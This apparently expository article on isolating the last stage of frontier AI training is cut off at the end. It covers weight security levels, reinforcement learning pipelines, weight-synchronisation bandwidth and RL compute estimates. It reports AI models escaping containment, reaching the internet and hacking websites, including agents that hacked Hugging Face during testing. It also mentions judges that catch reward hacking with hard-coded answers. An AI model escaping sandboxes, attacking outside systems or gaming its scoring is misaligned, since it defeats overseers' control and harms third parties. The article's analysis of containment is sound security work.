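# Scaled reinforcement learning and the isolation of final AI training stages

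## What isolating the last part of training means

Isolating the last part of training is a proposed way to protect frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A developer would disconnect the machines that run the final stage of a model's training from outside networks. The rest of the company would stay connected, including the machines for earlier training, the offices and the services that customers use. This looks more manageable than isolating the whole company, which would change where staff work and how they get software and data.

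How manageable isolation is depends on what the last stage consists of. The proposal suits a model that learns nearly everything in one long run and then gets a short final stage of training. Since 2024, however, developers have put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Most of this practice comes late in training.

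### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Each training step compares an output with a target, calculates which direction each weight would have to move to improve the output (together, these directions are the gradient), and moves every weight a little. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Developers save checkpoints so that they lose hours of work instead of months when hardware fails, and so that they can test a half-finished model or return to an earlier one.

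Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, built its report on securing model weights around this fact. The weights are the product of all the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model, so a thief who takes them avoids that whole expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The size of the weights helps a defender, because they already took up terabytes in 2024 and a file that large is slow to smuggle out.

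Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a fixed body of data. Post-training covers all later changes that developers make to the weights, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An environment consists of the task and its tools, files, software and scoring rule. Any code or commands from a rollout run in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine set aside for that purpose.

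Pre-training is easier to isolate than RL. A laboratory can collect the pre-training data in advance and carry them in on disks, and the model only predicts text during pre-training. In RL, the model produces the data as it trains, often by operating real software.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping the model in

People who call for isolation worry that criminals, rival companies, insiders or foreign states may steal the model's weights. They also worry that a model in training may act on systems outside the laboratory or copy its own weights out.

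In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, pointed out that someone who steals a model can strip out the safety training its developer added before release, and the developer then has no say in who uses the model or for what (Thiergart, 2025). She also argued that laboratories should treat capable models as a new type of insider threat and build containment strong enough that a model cannot immediately copy itself out or take control of the data centre. She thought that no system specification could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that containment would give people time to find something better.

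RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. Escape by the models themselves became a practical concern in 2026, when leading American companies disclosed that models under development had got past their containment, reached the internet and broken into websites. More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, responded with a letter. According to UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet*, which relays a report by NDTV World, they asked every organisation that develops, deploys or tests models with cyber capabilities to physically disconnect those models from the internet.

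A defence against theft can do little against escape. Because the weights run to terabytes, a company can make theft very slow by capping outgoing data. But a command that damages someone else's server may be a few hundred bytes long, and no workable cap would stop it. A thief also wants the machines that hold the weights, while a model's commands run in sandboxes, which need not hold any. Theft is a risk as soon as the weights are worth stealing, but a model can act on outside systems only once somebody has given it tools, which for most models means during RL, and afterwards in testing and use.

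### Three grades of isolation

"Isolated" covers several quite different arrangements, and the useful way to sort them is by what may cross the boundary.

The mildest grade of isolation is the offline environment, in which the sandboxes cannot reach the live internet. The cluster around them may keep some outside connections, so engineers can still log in from their offices. OpenAI chose this grade for the frontier training it restarted on October 1, 2026, and kept browsers and coding tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Offline environments guard against a model acting on outside systems, as long as the model cannot escape its sandbox. They do little to prevent theft of the weights, because an intruder can still reach them through the cluster's remaining connections.

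A stricter arrangement is a closed cluster with a few managed connections, which RAND describes for the fourth of its five security levels. The weights sit in a protected setup, which may be a single device or an entire data centre. Every link to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, and limited-bandwidth cables keep each year's total output to a small fraction of the size of the weights. RAND's example is 5 percent. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly a page of plain text every two seconds for the whole facility. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

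The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, which has no network link to the outside. Data move in or out only by controlled physical transfer, for instance on an encrypted disk that several people have approved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean installing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. His objection is to air gaps, but InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports it alongside the news of OpenAI's offline training, so readers could easily take it as an objection to that policy. Removing a sandbox's web access does not require researchers to move to the data centre.

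### What RAND asks for at SL5

RAND's five security levels rank a system by the attackers it can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
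| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), renames these the weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, and adds a parallel scale for research secrets. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company publishes its level.

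At SL5, RAND offers two ways to store the weights. One is a "completely isolated network". Information rarely leaves it, several people must review and approve each transfer, and transfers can total no more than 50 gigabytes a month. The other is a specialised tamper-proof device that stores the weights and allows fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model) but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device like this. It expected that all production use would run on such devices and that the training environment, along with some or all of the research environment, would be in the isolated network.

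The monthly cap of 50 gigabytes protects a one-terabyte model less than it appears to. Stealing the whole model would take twenty months, but RAND advises anyone setting such limits to assume that a thief can make do with a compressed or partial copy, at most a tenth of the full size, which would take no more than two months. For a model of that size, the people who review each transfer therefore provide most of the protection, though the cap protects larger models more.

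SL5 also requires all software to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, and staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to repair a critical failure. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review even at SL4, because they depend on so many other packages. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

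This scheme does not set a separate boundary around the last stage of training. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. It puts fine-tuning under research, and at SL5 it expects all of training to take place inside the isolated network.

### Where the SL5 Standard draws its boundary

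The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has made the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into engineering requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to enable American laboratories to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

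An air gap surrounds the proposed SL5 Network, which contains model development, training and internal deployment. The public cannot reach any part of it. The network may span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, if encrypted links join them and every site meets the same physical standards. This partly answers Adler's worry about Iowa, since researchers could work from a hardened room near home, though each room must be windowless, shielded against radio emissions and constantly supervised.

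The SL5 Network has a second boundary inside it. Systems that work directly with the weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, inference or studying a model's inner workings, operate in Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider network. The enclaves' limits make it very awkward to spread one training run over several buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. They mention RL across sites as a speculative answer, with gradients carried between sites once a day on physical media.

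The standard applies to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds set by each company, and also to research, software, inputs and outputs that could help an adversary. This definition leaves a small opening for partial isolation, since a company might decide that a model becomes covered only late in its training and build the air gap around what follows. But the company would have to know in advance roughly when the model will cross the threshold, and Thiergart and colleagues put development inside the boundary along with training, so the draft gives this reading little support.

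As for escape, Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models (models that behave in ways their developers did not intend) among the insider threats, and they argue that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models. Their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models, but they expect later revisions to address them more directly.

### The argument for isolating only the last stage

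Partial isolation means isolating some assets or stages while the rest of the laboratory stays connected. Applied to the end of training, the case for it has four premises:

1. The final stage is small. It takes a minor share of the computing power, the machines and the time.
2. It is self-contained. Once the weights, the data and the software are inside, it needs little or nothing from outside.
3. It is distinct from what comes before and after, so a laboratory can tell which machines to isolate and for how long.
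4. The most valuable weights exist only from this stage on.

Therefore isolating the final stage is cheap and protects most of the value.

This argument is a reconstruction. Someone may have written it out in full, but the best-known published schemes do not contain it. RAND's SL5 covers training as a whole, the SL5 Standard also covers development and internal use, and the researchers' 2026 letter covers development, deployment and testing. The argument's premises appear separately, mostly as background assumptions. For example, RAND's SL3 provisions let "reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning efforts" reach the weights through two narrow functions. One takes in data and returns the model's final-layer results, and the other takes in gradients and returns gradients. In these provisions, RL is something trusted researchers do to a finished model through a restricted interface, and if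 it works that way, it is natural to think of it as small and self-contained.

Some related proposals would isolate a single activity. The Alignment Forum post *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* considers outside auditors, who need access to a model's weights to do good work but might leak them. It suggests auditing under the physical security of a SCIF, a room built for handling secret intelligence. RAND likewise allows, at SL3, an isolated room or network where a few engineers work on the weights freely, but warns that this costs more and scales badly. Both ideas concern small groups doing bounded work, where partial isolation is most plausible. The first three premises assert that the end of training resembles such work.

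Each of those premises can fail separately. A stage may last only a few weeks but use most of a company's chips, which makes it expensive to isolate. A compact stage may still depend on a steady supply from outside. In September 2026, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose posts InfoCom relays, wrote that training needs access to many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments. He was explaining why the constant advice to "just unplug it" annoyed him, so he was not neutral, but he was describing his own workplace. Distinctness fails if developers go back and forth between stages, for instance by taking a model out for testing and then resuming its training, because each move is another transfer to control.

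The premise that the final stage makes the model valuable is hard to reconcile with the premise that the stage is small. If the stage is small and cheap, a thief who steals the last checkpoint before it from the connected part of the laboratory already has most of what the developer paid for and can finish training at modest expense. If the stage makes the model valuable because it is long and costly, the thief gains less from that checkpoint, but isolating the stage is no longer cheap.

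A defender of the argument can reply that the last stage might need little computing power and still be hard to copy, because it depends on know-how and environments that a thief lacks. This is a fair reply, but it means that the know-how needs protecting rather than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that such knowledge is hard to protect through partial isolation. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and staff would carry them in and out of an isolated cluster every day. The same researchers accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. For such a company the reply fails, because the know-how is less well protected than the weights.

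If the aim is to contain the model, the fourth premise needs to be that the model acts on outside systems only from the final stage on. This is close to true of the earlier stages, because a model in pre-training issues no commands. But a model can also act on outside systems after the final stage. Engadget reported that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

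## How a large reinforcement learning run works

A laboratory's ability to isolate the final stage of training depends on which machines take part and what they send one another. In pre-training, one tightly connected group of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI) works through a fixed body of data. A large reinforcement learning run uses three groups of machines. The trainers update the weights, the rollout fleet runs copies of the current model, and a large number of ordinary servers host the sandboxes. Work passes between these groups in a loop, often for weeks.

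Academic groups and companies that release their models' weights have published the fullest accounts of such runs. Their runs are probably smaller than those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the steps of the loop are likely the same.

### One coding task, from start to finish

Many coding tasks start as real changes to open-source software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a collection of 21,336 tasks selected from 450,000 proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. A change qualifies only if some of the project's tests fail without it and pass with it, because those tests are later used for scoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters (weights). An AI agent set up the old version of the software, wrote a verifier (a program that runs the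 tests and returns a score) and packed the result into a container image, a saved copy of a working computer setup.

Suppose the task is to repair an invoicing program that crashes on 29 February. A control program draws the task from the pool and starts several independent attempts at it, because the update compares them. Each training step for *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a model from the company Prime Intellect, used 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts (called rollouts) in total.

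For every attempt, a worker program starts a fresh sandbox from the image and sends the bug report to a rollout machine, which runs the current model. The model writes some reasoning and a command, perhaps one that searches the code for date functions. The worker runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back. The model then writes its next command. This repeats until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit, which Prime Intellect set at 200 turns for software tasks.

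To score each submitted repair, Reflection AI applied it in a second, clean environment, so that nothing the model had altered in its own sandbox could affect the tests. A repair that passed went to a judge, a separate model with fixed weights, which checked for cheating such as hard-coded answers. If the judge found any, the attempt received no more reward than a failed one.

Finished rollouts go to the trainers as numbers rather than text. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the rollout machines send, for each token, its ID, the version of the weights that produced it, and the logarithm of the probability the model gave it when generating it. The trainers use these records to calculate an update to the weights, and the rollout fleet then receives the new weights.

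### The update rule

In its simplest form, the update for one task is:

θ′ = θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x; θ), with Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

- θ is the full list of weights before the update, and θ′ is the list afterwards.
- x is the task, yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, and G is the number of attempts.
- p(yᵢ | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ would write exactly yᵢ, given the task and the sandbox's replies along the way. Taking the logarithm turns a product over thousands of tokens into a sum.
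- ∇ is the gradient, here pointing in the direction that makes that attempt likelier.
- rᵢ is the attempt's score, r̄ is the average score of all G attempts, and Aᵢ, the difference, is the attempt's advantage.
- η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts repair the invoicing program and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The update makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the four successes and less likely to write what it wrote in the failures. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, so Prime Intellect's software discarded such groups.

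Most of the published systems use some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, left out that division. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every attempt in a group is correct, dividing by the spread greatly magnifies trivial differences in behaviour.

### How many machines, and which of them hold the weights

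The trainers need the whole model to calculate the gradient, and they also need the gradients and the optimiser's running records. They split the weights across many GPUs. The rollout machines have to run the model, so each rollout engine (a group of GPUs that answers requests together) holds a complete copy.

In most published runs, the rollout fleet is larger than the trainer, because writing out long attempts token by token is slow. Agents also make the model reread a growing conversation at every turn. Through much of its run, Reflection AI counted more fresh input tokens than generated ones, even though the machines reused over 94 percent of earlier reading. Prime Intellect got the best throughput with about three rollout servers for each training server. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rollout fleet two to three times the size of the trainer. The two were the same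 size in the tests of *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service, with a 35-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Training GPUs | Rollout GPUs | Rollout share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam, at its largest | 1,920 | 8,576 | 82% |
| *INTELLECT-3* | 128 | 352 | 73% |
| *Sandman*, 64-GPU tests | 32 | 32 | 50% |

Sandboxes are far more numerous and far smaller. In most of the *Sandman* tests, each sandbox had two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. The service reached 11,858 sandboxes at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's platform, says that a single job may request up to 32,000. A one-terabyte model would need more than a hundred times the memory of one *Sandman* sandbox, but a sandbox doesn't need to hold the model because it only runs the commands it receives and returns their output.

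| Part of the system | What it holds | The trained model's full weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | The weights in pieces, gradients, optimiser records | Yes |
| Rollout fleet | A complete copy in every engine | Yes, many copies |
| Checkpoint storage | Saved copies for recovery and testing | Yes |
| Control program | Task queues, scores and records of versions | Depends on the design |
| Judge | The weights of a different, fixed model | No |
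| Sandboxes | One task's files, software and processes | No |

Whether the control program handles the weights depends on how they are sent to the rollout machines. At Reflection AI, it handled only metadata, and the rollout machines pulled new weights directly from the trainers' memory. In the *INTELLECT-3* design, the program that hands out tasks also relays the weights from the trainer to the rollout machines, so an attacker who controlled it could access the weights.

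A boundary around only the trainers would therefore exclude most of the machines that hold the weights, which in Beam's case means more than 8,000 GPUs. The boundary also has to include the rollout fleet and the checkpoint storage, but the sandboxes could in principle stay outside it.

Some developers run the loop in ways that don't fit within such a boundary. Cursor trained Composer 2, which builds on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5, using GPUs in three regions and sandbox servers in four. A separate company, Fireworks AI, ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, which received each new version of the model through shared cloud storage. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an even looser arrangement, with updates on trusted central machines and rollouts on scattered machines that did not need to be trusted. This suits a developer that plans to publish its model, but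 a laboratory that wanted to keep its weights secret could not send them to strangers' machines.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

The simplest schedule is synchronous. The trainers wait while the fleet produces a complete batch of rollouts, then update the weights while the fleet waits, so every rollout comes from the latest weights. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a synchronous system in which the same 16 servers, with eight GPUs each, switch between the two jobs.

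Synchronous training wastes GPU time when some rollouts take much longer than others. The median Beam rollout finished in about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 percent took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Under a synchronous schedule, thousands of GPUs would have sat idle until that rollout finished.

Asynchronous training lets both groups work at once. The fleet produces a first batch with the starting weights, θ₀. While the trainers use that batch to compute new weights, θ₁, the fleet produces a second batch, still with θ₀. As a result, the second batch comes from weights that are one version old when the trainers use it.

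Many systems go further and replace the weights in the middle of an attempt. The rollout machine pauses briefly, loads the new version and continues from the same point, so the model might start on the invoicing bug as version 100 and finish as version 106. At Prime Intellect, a training step took about 25 minutes with these mid-attempt updates and more than twice as long without them.

### Staleness

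Staleness is the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights the trainers are now changing. In Beam's training, the average token was five versions old when the trainers used it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while a rollout is running from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits to be used. A laboratory can reduce the second kind by starting fewer rollouts at once, but the trainers may then have too little to train on.

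Stale rollouts cause trouble because the update rule assumes that rollouts are a fair sample of the current model's behaviour, and this becomes less true the further the weights have moved. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its stored probability under the old ones. If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current weights give it 0.3, its contribution is multiplied by 1.5. The correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is extreme, so Prime Intellect ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5 and discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) describes another asynchronous system, which instead sets a fixed maximum K on the number of versions between a rollout and the weights it updates.

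Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how stale rollouts can be before training collapses, meaning that the average score drops suddenly and severely. They sent new weights to the rollout side once every S updates, so the rollouts were between 0 and S − 1 versions old, and (S − 1)/2 on average. They varied S and the learning rate η in small models with one and three billion parameters, and ran further tests on a model with eight billion.

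The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so a run that synchronised half as often had to take steps about half as large. This is because the gap between old and new weights is the sum of all the steps taken since the last synchronisation, and so depends on both their number and their size. In unstable runs, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Lowering the rate may therefore only postpone collapse, and a long rise in scores does not show that a run is stable.

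Song and colleagues used plain GRPO with no extra correction for staleness, on models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones. Better methods can probably tolerate more lag, and the exact limits will vary by model. But the basic trade-off follows from how the weights move, so it is likely to hold for larger models too.

### The traffic of weight synchronisation

To keep staleness low, the trainers have to send new weights to the fleet often. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits, so sending it in 60 seconds requires about 133 gigabits per second. If the trainers send an update every ten minutes, each full copy of the model in the fleet receives 144 updates a day, or 144 TB, and a fleet with 100 copies receives 14,400 TB.

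The rollouts sent back contain far less data than the weights, even with their probabilities and other records included. If all 4,096 rollouts in one of Prime Intellect's batches had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, their token IDs would have filled only about a gigabyte at four bytes each.

Inside a data centre, 133 gigabits per second is a modest rate. Each link in Prime Intellect's cluster ran at 400 gigabits per second, so it could carry the terabyte in 20 seconds. Handling the weights at each end usually takes longer than sending them. Trainers and rollout engines split the model differently, so the software has to rearrange the weights as well as copy them, as *WeightBridge* (2026) explains. In the system described in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), about 260 GB went to six engines after every step. The network transfer alone would have taken about 0.7 seconds per receiving server,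 but gathering, converting and loading the weights brought each update to between 15 and 18 seconds.

That delay matters because in many systems generation stops while the new weights load. *When Shards Fly* (2026) notes that when all engines must switch together, the pause lasts as long as the slowest one takes. An 18-second pause every ten minutes idles the fleet 3 percent of the time, and a 200-second pause idles it a third of the time. *fabric-lib* (2025) says updates usually take tens to hundreds of seconds for trillion-parameter models, and reports a 1.3-second update from 256 training GPUs to 128 rollout GPUs.

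A laboratory can also reduce the traffic by sending only the weights that differ from the last version. Each RL step changes most weights so little that many of them stay the same when rounded to the 16-bit form the fleet uses. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that sending only the changed values cuts the traffic about 79-fold and still lets the receiver rebuild the new version exactly. Cursor's updates for its trillion-parameter model came to "a handful of gigabytes" per step, so the company could send them through ordinary cloud storage to clusters with no direct link to the trainers.

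Even patches would exceed the data limits in high-security schemes. RAND's SL5 allows 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network. A 79-fold reduction turns the terabyte into a patch of about 13 GB, so the cap would allow about four updates a month. A run that updates every ten minutes needs 4,320. A laboratory that respects the cap therefore has to keep the trainers and the rollout fleet on the same side of the connection.

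Patches also weaken the protection that comes from the size of the weights, because a thief who already has a recent version needs only the differences. Under partial isolation, someone who had stolen the last checkpoint before RL could try to steal only the changes that RL made. It is less clear how small those changes are after a full run, because the published figures compare neighbouring versions and the differences add up over thousands of updates.

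### If a courier replaces the link

A large laboratory may lack the power or space for a run at one site and want to spread it over several. The SL5 Standard requires any transfer above a Weight Enclave's outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media, so the sites would depend on couriers.

The obstacle is the time it takes to transport the data, which compression does not reduce. The volume is manageable because a terabyte fits on a single drive.

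Suppose the trainers are at one site and the rollout fleet at another, the trainers update every ten minutes, and a courier brings new weights once a day. Then S is 144. The rollouts are 143 versions old just before each delivery and about 72 versions old on average, compared with five in Beam's training. If the journey takes twelve hours, both ages rise by 72. If the 1/S rule held that far, a run that was stable with synchronisation every eight updates would need a learning rate one-eighteenth as large, and it would probably need many more updates to learn as much.

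Published tests have used delays much shorter than a day. *GEPO* (2025) simulated training over the internet with delays of up to half an hour. *AuroraRL* (2026) ran trainers and rollout machines on different continents, but a working network connected them, so the rollouts stayed only one step behind the trainers.

The trainers could instead wait for the courier and make one update a day from a very large batch. None of the data would be stale, but a four-week run would have 28 updates, about as many as Prime Intellect's trainers made in half a day.

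A more promising arrangement puts a complete loop at each site, with its own trainers, rollout fleet and sandboxes. Rollouts stay fresh because each site uses its own, and the sites exchange only their updates to the model. This is close to the daily exchange of gradients that Thiergart and colleagues mention. The paper on sparse updates includes a related method, PULSELoCo, in which several trainers start from the same weights and each take a set number of steps independently before they synchronise. With a daily exchange, the trainers become stale instead of the rollouts, because each site trains for a day without the other sites' changes, and those changes may conflict when they are combined. It is an open question whether a frontier run can tolerate 144 separate steps between exchanges. Every site would also hold a full copy of the weights, so each would need the full set of protections.

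## How much compute reinforcement learning now takes

The argument for partial isolation starts from the premise that the last stage of training is small. This was true in 2024, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributed 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 0.2 percent, to supervised fine-tuning and RL combined. But by February 2026, Cursor was reporting that it had used more compute to post-train one of its coding models than it took to pre-train the base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less, so most claims about their RL compute rest on outsiders' estimates.

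### Four measures of size

People who talk about the size of RL may mean any of four things:

- the number of arithmetic operations RL takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication)
- RL's share of all the computing that went into one model
- the cost of RL in dollars
- the share of a laboratory's whole research compute that goes to final training runs, the runs that produce its released models.

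These measures can give very different answers for the same run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it could perform per second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training. They assume a lower range for RL, which spends much of its time generating text, but give it as 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

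Suppose pre-training and RL each take 10²⁵ operations. If the chips reach 25 percent of peak speed in pre-training and 10 percent in RL, then RL takes two and a half times as many GPU-hours as pre-training, or 71 percent of the total. If they reach only 5 percent in RL, its share rises to 83 percent. GPU-hours are a more relevant measure than operations here, because a laboratory that isolates a training stage has to isolate the machines that run it. A claim that RL has "caught up" with pre-training in operations therefore probably understates the share of machine time that isolation would affect.

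### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning (RL) it used to train o1. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord, working from outside the company, estimated that for the first reasoning models, RL added roughly 1 percent to the compute used to train the base model.

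DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on V3, is the best check on his figure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero (a companion model), 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 hours is about 5 percent of the GPU time that went into V3, or under 2 percent without R1-Zero. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total cost is $294,000. The list leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which ran on a different type of chip.

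A 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, was much higher. Its *How far can reasoning models scale* put R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ operations and $1 million, roughly 20 percent of the cost of pre-training V3. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours. At the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for this chip, those hours would yield only about 5 × 10²³ operations even at full speed throughout. At 5 to 20 percent utilisation, they would yield between 3 × 10²² and 10²³, or about 1 to 4 percent of the operations Epoch AI attributes to V3. The exact figure depends on the number format DeepSeek used, but Epoch AI's estimate looks several times too high, and Ord's 1 percent looks about right.

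Some developers used even less compute for RL. According to Epoch AI, the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 RL steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. Epoch AI guessed that attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which would total about 460 million tokens and take less than 0.01 percent of the pre-training compute.

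Unlike o1, both models learned before RL from worked examples written by other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's model and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's. Their tiny RL stages are therefore weak evidence of how much RL it takes to advance the frontier. They are relevant to theft, though, because a developer that can learn from a leader's outputs needs much less RL than the leader did. Isolating the leader's final training stage does not stop anyone from collecting those outputs after release.

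In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

### Growth during 2025

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. A chart in the launch broadcast showed o3 with ten times o1's training compute. The presenters did not say which compute the chart measured, but Epoch AI argued that it was almost certainly RL compute. Its evidence was an early version of o1 on the same chart, which had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored around 25 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with that little total training would have solved almost none of the problems.

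Epoch AI extrapolated from this one jump to the whole industry. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months from roughly R1's level, it would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

The largest runs used over 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Epoch AI's figure for R1. At the assumed pace of a tenfold increase every 3 to 5 months, closing that gap would take 7 to 11 months if the largest runs stay the same size. If R1 used only 10²³ operations, it would take 9 to 15 months, so even a large error in the starting point changes the date by only a few months. The assumed pace matters more, and it is based on a single comparison between two models. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems to train on.

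While RL used little compute relative to pre-training, this growth added little to total training compute, as Ord's examples show. If r is the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, the total is proportional to 1 + r, and ten times as much RL multiplies it by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

| RL compute relative to pre-training | RL's share of the model's training | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
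|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 9% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 50% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 91% | 9.2 times as much |

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had reached roughly the third row. Its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier RL run at the company. The announcement doesn't give the number of operations, so "at pretraining scale" could mean that RL took as many operations as pre-training or only that it ran on as many machines. Ord thought a chart from the launch video suggested that RL took as many operations.

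Other claims from the launch are harder to reconcile with this account. According to the trade publication R&D World, Musk said that Grok 4 had ten times as much training as Grok 3, and xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said that it had ten times as much RL compute as any rival model. If Grok 4's pre-training was about the size of Grok 3's, an equal amount of RL would only have doubled the total. For a tenfold rise, pre-training must have grown too, or RL must have used far more compute than pre-training. Ba's comparison is even less well supported, because xAI's rivals do not publish their RL compute.

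In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but were probably close.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

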